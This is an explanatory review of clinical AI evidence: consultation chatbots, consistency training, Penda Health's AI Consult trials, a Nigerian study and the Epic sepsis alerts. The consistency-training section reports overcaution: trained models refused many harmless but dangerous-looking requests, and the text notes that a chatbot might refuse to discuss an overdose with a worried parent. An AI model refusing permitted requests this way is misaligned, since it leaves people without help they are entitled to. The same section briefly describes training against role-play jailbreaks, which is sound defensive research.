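*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is a blinded comparison of three models' answers to questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the best answers, but all three models underestimated how urgent some cases were and missed warning signs.

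In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested how newer models begin a conversation (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). They gave OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 four cases that open with a vague, misspelled message. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal diabetes, a skipped insulin injection and strange breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

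In nine of the 12 conversations, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of their first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illness or medication. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three models identified the danger. All three immediately responded to an alarming first message, "chest hurt", with a list of emergency signs and questions. The newer models therefore seem to share the weakness that Bean and colleagues found, in that they can interpret the facts but do not reliably prompt patients for them.

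### Fixes outside the model

The simplest fix is to tell people how to write their messages. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) gives different tips for different models. It advises GPT-4o users to word things tentatively, because confident statements sway that model too much. It also advises them to supply a complete history, examination findings and test results, but someone at home with a stomach ache has no examination findings. Tentative wording is also risky, since hesitant messages changed the self-care advice in Gourabathina and colleagues' tests. Tips for one model may not suit another, and this fix leaves the responsibility with a person who may be ill, frightened or in pain.

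A structured intake form asks everyone the same basic questions, so patients do not have to guess what matters. A form that always asked about diabetes would have brought out the decisive fact in the vomiting case. But a form misses anything its designers left out, and every extra question takes time, even for patients who only have a cold.

The evidence for forms is limited. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after using a symptom checker. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public website that offers both a fixed questionnaire and a chatbot. Users chose between the two, so differences in the results may come from differences between the people who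 chose each one. A fair comparison would assign people to one or the other at random.

Another option is a program that rewrites messages into a standard form before the model reads them. Fixing stray spaces and capital letters this way is easy and carries little medical risk. Rewriting whole messages is harder. In a separate test on 1,333 cases written by clinicians, Gourabathina and colleagues found that altered text reduced diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in multi-turn conversations. When the model received a summary of the conversation instead, accuracy still fell by 7.2 points. Removing signs of gender lowered accuracy by 7.3 to 8.5 points, depending on the format.

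Rewriting can also delete useful information. A summary might turn "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" into "severe headache". *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares how clinicians and models respond to changes in gender, style and format, warns that some formats may hide or play down clinical information. Rewriting programs also can't restore facts that the patient never typed.

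### A chatbot that asks first

A chatbot can ask for the missing facts. Hua and colleagues gave the models a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, challenge unsafe plans, direct the patient to the right level of care, and write a summary for a clinician. The instruction did not mention any particular disease.

The number of conversations in which the models gave home-care advice before the patient's first answer fell from nine of 12 to none. The number in which they wrote a summary for a clinician rose from none to ten. The models had already challenged dangerous plans in eight of nine cases and now did so in all nine. In the one earlier failure, a man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep", and OpenAI's model assumed he meant water.

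The instruction did not make the models ask the right question. In a second test, another AI model played the patient and revealed facts only when asked. Diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. In all six conversations about the sore calf, the models asked enough to learn of a long car journey, a risk factor for blood clots. The samples are tiny, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict how conversations with real people would fail. Hua and colleagues call such instructions stopgaps because their effect may change when a provider updates the model. But they cost very little, and a company that runs its own consumer chatbot can add one without patients having to do anything.

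People also have to notice the chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a chatbot that was instructed and further trained to seek out details. In an early round of interviews, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for four turns before answering. In the next round, the chatbot gave longer answers with questions scattered through them, and only one person in ten answered any. Some took the questions as rhetorical. The designers then put the questions in one column and the provisional answer in another.

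In a blinded test, 130 people used this version and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for their own health questions. The new chatbot asked a question in its first reply in about 96% of the conversations that participants shared, compared with 10% for Gemini. Participants found it more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The test changed the model and the screen layout together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

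It also measured satisfaction rather than accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three companies' chatbots, while ten laypeople gave them all similarly good ratings. A patient's approval is therefore weak evidence that the advice is right.

In a later study at one hospital, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched every chat. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation under the preset safety rules, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six conversations. Google's parent company paid for the study, which had no comparison group. Constant supervision makes such a service safer, but it uses the staff time that a chatbot is supposed to save.

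### Training for consistency

Irrelevant wording calls for a different repair, and consistency training is the most direct attempt to change the model itself. Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested it on two other problems: agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and answering a harmful request that someone has disguised, for example as role-play. Applied to a patient's message, their main method would work like this:

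1. Choose a clean message, x, that the model already answers well.
2. Make an altered version, x′, with the same medical content but with typing errors or a different tone.
3. Give x to the current model and save its answer, y.
4. Train the model to produce y when it receives x′.
5. Repeat with many messages and many kinds of alteration, then test on alterations that were not in the training set.

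In step 4, the training program adjusts the model to reduce

−log p(y | x′)

where p(y | x′) is the probability that the model gives the saved answer y to the altered message. The quantity falls as that probability rises. A second version of the method compares the model's internal signals instead of its answers. It trains the model so that the signals produced by x′ resemble those produced by x.

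The model generates the example answers used to train it, so nobody has to write them. If the provider changes its guidelines, it can use the model to generate a new set. The training set can also be small. Irpan and colleagues used between 830 and 1,330 examples per model to teach resistance to disguised requests. On one test of such requests, the share that got a harmful answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

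The trained model was also more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two sets of tests, it answered 5.7% of the disguised harmful requests and 75.5% of the harmless ones. The version that works on internal signals answered more of both, 38.1% of the harmful requests and 88.3% of the harmless ones. The researchers expect adding harmless examples to training would reduce unnecessary refusals, but they did not test this. A medical chatbot with a similar fault might refuse to discuss an overdose with a worried parent.

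Consistency training also copies whatever the clean answer contains. If that answer wrongly advises a patient to stay at home, training teaches the model to give the same advice for every altered version of the message. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only prompts that the model already handled safely. In medicine, doctors would probably have to do that sorting. The models in Bean and colleagues' trial chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, even with complete information.

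### When the wording matters

Step 2 requires someone to judge which changes are medically irrelevant. In these invented messages, similar changes have different consequences:

| Original | Altered version | Should the reply change? |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been vomiting since last night." | "Sorry, I think I've sort of been vomiting since last night?" | No. The hesitation is just a way of speaking. |
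| "I have diabetes and I'm vomiting. I took my insulin." | "I have diabetes and I'm vomiting. I think I took my insulin." | Yes. A missed dose could lead to ketoacidosis. |
| "I'm a man of 30. My calf is sore after a long drive." | "I'm a woman of 30. My calf is sore after a long drive." | Yes. The chatbot should also ask about pregnancy and hormonal contraception, which raise the risk of a clot. |

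If a developer decides that hesitant language is irrelevant, they might train the model to answer hesitant and confident messages the same way. The model would learn to ignore the vomiting patient's apologetic tone, as it should. But for the diabetic patient, the developer would save a reply that assumes the insulin dose was taken, then train the model to give the same reply when the patient is unsure. This would make the model more consistent but also more dangerous, a problem called over-invariance. Gradient reversal, the technique that made a network less sensitive to ink on skin, would cause the same problem if a developer used it to remove all information about sex.

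Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Researchers often train image models to ignore changes below a certain size, so that an attacker cannot fool them by altering a few pixels. But changing only 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues made small changes of this kind and asked 40 people what the new digits were.

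In one test on images that had been altered so that people saw a different digit, an ordinary model agreed with people on 80% of the images. The three models most resistant to that kind of change agreed on only 27% to 47%. Another model had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any change up to a set size. On 100 altered images within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change within the limit could turn one digit into another.

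The trade-off arises because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters meaning. If a model learns to ignore changes larger than the smallest one that gives a particular input a new meaning, it will miss some changes that matter. If it learns to ignore only smaller changes, it may still react to larger ones that don't matter. The same is true of patients' messages. Adding "I think" can change the right advice, while a long apology may change nothing. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a measure of difference that always matches meaning is as hard as solving the original classification task perfectly.

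They also tried a partial remedy, training on slightly shifted and rotated digits. This gave the model examples of changes that really are irrelevant, and it agreed with people more often. Models trained to ignore large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary model.

Later work on language models supports the same conclusion. Gupta and colleagues' models, for example, learned to ignore helpful hints along with misleading ones. Irpan and colleagues warn that their own models might have learned to ignore too much, and say their tests were not exhaustive.

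A developer could look for this damage by testing both kinds of message pair and scoring them separately. One score would measure whether the chatbot keeps its advice the same when a change is irrelevant, and the other whether it alters its advice when a change matters. Doctors would have to label each pair individually, because the same two words can be a habit of speech in one message and a warning in another.

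## AI warnings to clinicians in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In 2024 Penda gave them an AI tool whose advice was usually sound, but they often ignored it. Penda kept the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and changed nearly everything around it. After these changes, the clinicians' notes contained fewer errors, but a randomised trial did not show that patients had better outcomes.

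### A tool that waited for a question

The first version of the tool, AI Consult, appeared in February 2024 as a button in the electronic medical record. A clinician who wanted a second opinion clicked the button, chose a type of feedback and read the reply. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, with use rising from 4% to 47%. A clinician who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to click the button, and the study warns that such overconfidence leads to underuse of tools designed this way.

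Clinicians often did not act on the AI's advice, even when they had asked for it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%.

The reviewers also found actively harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), although they changed only 38% of notes overall. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. Penda's own quality team had found no harmful advice in an earlier audit of 100 cases. That result would be very unlikely if the true rate was near 7.8%, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

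### What Penda changed

Penda launched the second version in January 2025, and Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Nobody has to ask for advice. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another part of the record, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

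- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or leave alone.
- Red means a serious safety concern and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The red pop-up combines two kinds of practice fix. A software guard makes sure the warning interrupts the clinician, but the clinician chooses whether to act on it and can close the pop-up without changing the decision.

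Penda had to experiment with the timing of the check. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Checking each field as the clinician left it solved that problem, but closing a red warning also counted as leaving a field, so the software checked the next, half-written field and could raise another red warning. Engineers found this loop in testing and removed it.

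Penda set the thresholds in the prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with each set of notes, which defines the three colours and gives examples of each. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, count as red because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also raised red warnings about gaps in the patient's history. Those warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far longer notes than these clinics normally keep, so Penda made the rule more lenient. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives another example, a warning about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Such warnings can cause alert fatigue, as can hospital sepsis alerts. Penda could correct them by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

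Some problems appeared only in working clinics. Penda's team watched clinicians use the tool and found that replies came too late because many requests reached the system at once. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit, so a warning about a medicine could arrive after the patient had received it. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which was a major change for some.

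Penda also worked to persuade clinicians. Managers and respected colleagues explained the tool and coached clinicians individually. Each clinician learned how often they left a red warning unresolved and which tenth of their peers they ranked in. Many were surprised by their ranking.

### The 2025 study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other half, so that Korom and colleagues could count the warnings those clinicians would have seen. The researchers analysed 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits.

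At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid triggering warnings, and the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. The change was uneven, and the least responsive clinicians slipped back towards the end of the study.

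The physicians' ratings also improved after the first month. The table shows how much lower the error rate was for clinicians with the tool than for the comparison group.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

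The data do not separate the effect of coaching, which began in earnest after the first month, from the effects of other changes. Korom and colleagues take the difference between the periods as evidence for the coaching, but during the first month Penda also made the tool faster, adjusted its thresholds and fixed a fault that sometimes kept red warnings from appearing. Clinicians were gaining practice too. The comparison group helps to rule out causes that affected everyone, such as a change in the illnesses going around, but it cannot separate Penda's improvements from one another, because they all reached the same clinicians at about the same time. To measure the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach a random half of the clinicians who had the tool.

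Chance may also explain part of the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in treatment errors ran from −3.0% to 11.1% in the first month and from 6.8% to 18.3% afterwards, so the two overlap.

Many treatment errors remained with the tool in use. It prevented about one in every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to 50%. Physicians found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits when the last check of the treatment was red and in 33.6% when it was green, so the colours were informative. But an error rate of one in three after a green result suggests that the model missed many errors or that the physicians were strict. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

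Judging care from notes is also a problem because a fuller note can look like better care even if the patient receives the same treatment. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters, compared with 490 in the comparison group. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the notes, it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians found only 12.7%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have been learning to satisfy a language model.

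The extra care made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Over 1,000 visits, a 3.4-minute difference adds up to about 57 hours of clinicians' time.

Staff safety reports from the study describe two deaths. A young adult in the comparison group, where the tool's warnings were hidden, died after a visit for chest pain that had triggered several red warnings. In the other group, an infant died after the tool had recommended oxygen. This was in the first month, when red warnings did not appear reliably, and the investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen them. The model had given the right advice, but the software around it may not have displayed it.

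OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and another ten for Penda. OpenAI concluded that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor", and it benefits from that conclusion because it sells the model. This does not make the conclusion wrong, but it is a good reason to give more weight to the trial that followed.

### The randomised trial

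*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tool helped patients. The trial ran from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers. The researchers randomly assigned the officers to work with or without the tool, which used a newer release of GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

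The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

The trial counted slightly more treatment failures with the tool than without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, where a figure below 1 favours the tool. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients in the comparison group and only 90 in the tool group. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, so the trial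 did not prove a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the decrease in the adjusted odds.

The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Its designers planned for a tool that would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

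The notes did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool. For the diagnosis, the odds were 1.74 times as high. The model cost $0.04 a patient, and spending on antibiotics was $0.15 a patient lower, although that comparison leaves out the cost of building and running the rest of the system. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, unlike in the earlier study, where the tool added time.

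### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The same physicians examined 1,000 cases with red warnings and rated the model's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% and mostly so in 42.4%, about 92% in all. They rated it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2% and were neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought that 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified.

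These figures partly support OpenAI's conclusion. If 92% of the warnings were already sound, a better model could improve only a small share of them. Meanwhile, clinicians were not using much of the good advice. Agweyu and colleagues wanted to see how the tool performed under routine conditions, and the trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage its use. Uneven use may have weakened the tool's effect on patients.

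However, advice can be safe and appropriate but not very useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that the recommendations help about half the time and are rarely wrong. In one case, she thought a baby had a cold, but a yellow warning about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A warning to add one more line to the notes may be just as correct, but following it would probably not change what happens to the patient.

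The 92% figure also depends on what clinicians wrote down. If a clinician doesn't record an important symptom, the model can't take it into account, and a reviewer reading the same notes may not notice the omission. A study in Nigeria avoided this problem by having a second clinician examine each patient.

### A different result in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 patients at two clinics in the city of Kano. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and afterwards compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. Neither plan affected the patient's care.

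The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the feedback, and said that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, too small a difference to distinguish from no change. The revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a needed medicine, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

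Laboratory results followed a similar pattern. After the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and only one of each was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these three conditions did not change significantly.

Three academic physicians read the notes of 59 of these patients, and by their ratings the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 points. By the ratings of the physicians who had met those patients, the drop was only 3.6 points, which could have been chance. The researchers had chosen patients with high or sharply changed harm ratings, so the gap may differ for other patients. The academics also gave more credit for treating high blood pressure, and their longer training may have made them better judges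 of its risks. But the disagreement shows why better notes in Kenya are weak evidence of better care.

Abaluck and colleagues then used GPT-5 to sort the model's recommendations by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The last column follows from their counts.

| Effect on the plan | Recommendations per patient | Share followed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 37% |
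| Further from the physician's plan | 1.32 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 19% |

The health workers were barely more likely to accept helpful advice than unhelpful advice. Persuading them to follow more of the AI's advice would have added about two unhelpful changes for every three helpful ones. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard because physicians make mistakes too, but the laboratory results also suggest that the advice was often poor.

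Missing information explains only part of this. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved. Its advice on prescriptions did not change significantly, and the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

The two countries' results are not directly comparable. The Nigerian health workers had a different role from Kenya's clinical officers, and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. They also received a written second opinion on every plan, whereas Penda had spent months deciding which problems justified interrupting a clinician. Still, the Nigerian study shows that low adherence can hide problems with the advice itself. Coaching helps only if the advice is better than the decision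 it replaces, and the best way to find out is to have someone else examine the patient.

### A better model or a faster one

Nobody appears to have tested the model fix of replacing GPT-4o and leaving everything else at Penda the same. The swap would be easy because AI Consult relies on a prompt that can work with any general model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. Korom and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had advantages on difficult medical questions, but Penda decided that a quick reply mattered more. A stronger model whose warning arrives after the patient has left could prevent fewer errors than a weaker one that answers in three seconds. Newer models may be both fast and accurate, and Penda could test one on real visits before showing clinicians its warnings, using the silent mode it built for its comparison group.

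Forcing clinicians to follow every red warning would be a riskier change. In the trial, it would have imposed the good advice they had neglected, but also the 4.2% of advice that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate. Penda left the final decision with the clinician, and Agweyu and colleagues state that clinicians kept full responsibility for their patients. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool fell outside its remit. Penda's managers can see each warning and what the clinician did about it. Clinicians, who often see five or six patients an hour, may therefore have to answer for ignoring a good warning as well as for following a bad one.

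## The Epic sepsis alert in American hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals had a different problem from Penda, where clinicians often ignored sound warnings. The hospitals used an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Many of its warnings were false, and many true ones came after a doctor had started to act. Two remedies have followed: a planned response that makes better use of the alert, and a new model from the company that sells it.

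That company is Epic Systems, whose medical record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to its chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. According to the same article, sepsis accounts for a third of the country's hospital deaths, and early treatment is key to survival. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The software uses the patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes and shows an alert when the score passes a threshold.

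### Warnings that came after the doctor had acted

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2 p.m., the treatment enters the record, the score rises, and an alert appears at 2:30. The alert is correct, but it doesn't help the doctor, because the antibiotics that raised the score were a result of the doctor's own suspicion, like the ink in skin photographs.

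In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, at a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. If clinicians had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would have evaluated 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis in the next four hours. Of the patients the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics, so clinicians were recognising many cases without its help.

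Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls Epic's definition of sepsis, which is based on billing codes, imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

A second Michigan study, published in 2024, examined the timing directly in about 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Most of the model's apparent performance therefore came from scores recorded when clinicians already suspected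 sepsis.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of more than 800,000 hospital stays at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for those nine hospitals, and gives an average of 0.65 when they are combined with the two Michigan studies.

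### A planned response at MetroHealth

MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland that serves many poorer patients, used the first model and got better results. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) describes about two years of work, beginning with nine months in which the model ran silently in the emergency department. At a threshold of 5, its sensitivity was 89.5% for patients with a suspected infection who went on to die or spend three days in intensive care, and its specificity was 68.4%. The alert would have appeared fewer than 12 times a day. In 53.6% of cases, it would have come before the patient received antibiotics, when it could still have sped up treatment.

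A committee of doctors, pharmacists and data specialists then planned what should happen after an alert. The hospital had no standard team response to sepsis, so the committee wrote one and taught it to the staff. They aimed for faster antibiotics, which meant involving pharmacists. The alert appeared as a marker on the department's patient board, without a number to interpret, and a pharmacist was notified at the same time.

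In late 2019, the hospital tested the alert in a randomised trial. The model scored every adult in the emergency department, but the last digit of each patient's internal ID number determined whether staff saw the alert. Epic's only role was to supply information about its system.

| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
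| Median time from antibiotic order to dose | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) |

The differences in treatment time and days out of hospital were statistically significant, but the difference in deaths was not (p = 0.077). The two groups were about equally likely to receive antibiotics, so faster treatment did not come from giving the drugs to more people.

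The trial was small and took place at one hospital. It may also have stopped because the results looked good, and trials that stop for that reason tend to exaggerate the benefit. Tarabichi wrote in AJMC, a journal on managed care, that five months into the study it had become clear that withholding the alert from other patients would be unethical.

Tarabichi argues that validation studies test a score in isolation, while hospitals use it to support a team. The trial gives some evidence for this. The time between ordering an antibiotic and giving it fell by almost half, and a prediction cannot shorten that step unless someone acts on it. Notifying the pharmacist probably shortened it. However, staff had learned the new response before the trial and could use it for both groups, so the trial measured only what the alert and the pharmacist's notification together added. A third group, in which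 a doctor's own suspicion triggered the notification, would have shown how much the model contributed.

The model also performed better in this setting than the Michigan figures suggest. Currey and Tarabichi later measured an AUC of 0.77 for the first version in the emergency department of a similar hospital. MetroHealth had limited the alert to the department where it worked relatively well and checked its timing before showing it to anyone. The trial is good evidence that a planned response can make a mediocre alert useful if enough warnings arrive before treatment. It does not suggest that the same plan would make an alert useful if its predictions were no better than chance.

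### A simpler score in Saudi Arabia

The SCREEN trial, published in JAMA in 2025, used no AI. Its alert relied on qSOFA, a bedside score with three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state. Any two within 12 hours triggered an alert. Tarabichi cites another study in which qSOFA caught only 53.6% of patients with the serious outcomes used in MetroHealth's silent test, at about the same specificity as Epic's score. If the response to an alert can compensate for a weak score, this trial should have had a good chance of showing it.

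To test the alert, the researchers first ran the software silently on hospital wards. They then switched on visible alerts in five randomly chosen wards at a time, usually every two months, until all the wards had them. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the patient's doctors, and the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it. NEJM Clinician reports that staff also received training in how to respond. Nurses and doctors each acknowledged alerts for a little over 70% of the patients who triggered one.

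Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, gives the results for 60,055 patients. In the last column, a figure below 1 favours the alert.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
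| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| Emergency "code blue" call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |

The raw death rates were almost identical, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert. This could happen because wards switched the alert on over time, so patients with a visible alert tended to arrive later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more had weakened immune systems. The adjustment is meant to account for these differences. If it succeeded, the alert prevented about one death for every 206 patients screened. But the benefit appears only in the adjusted figures, and the effects of a pandemic are especially hard to adjust for.

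The side effects may partly reflect more active treatment. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. The share who started new antibiotics rose from 72.2% to 80.8%. Antibiotics can lead to *C. difficile*, a bowel infection. The reason for the extra kidney treatment is less clear, and the pandemic could have contributed to that too. A hospital that judges such a programme only by the speed of treatment would miss these harms.

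### Epic's second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. Wong and colleagues write that it addressed earlier concerns about the method, including the use of antibiotics as an input. Epic also trained it to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records.

Clinicians' decisions still influence the new model to some extent. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists medication and procedures among the model's inputs. The sepsis definition also identifies suspected infection from the antibiotics and cultures that clinicians order, so a case of sepsis that nobody suspects or treats is counted as not sepsis in both training and testing.

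The new model is more accurate. Wong, who also led the 2021 Michigan study, and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained the new one locally. The new model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used for sepsis), the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system.

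False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with between 7% and 14% for the original model. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, clinicians at Michigan would have to answer 69 alerts. The equivalent figure in the 2021 study was 109, although that study used a different threshold and definition. The new model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30.1% of patients with sepsis met the definition during that period, and the accuracy figures exclude them.

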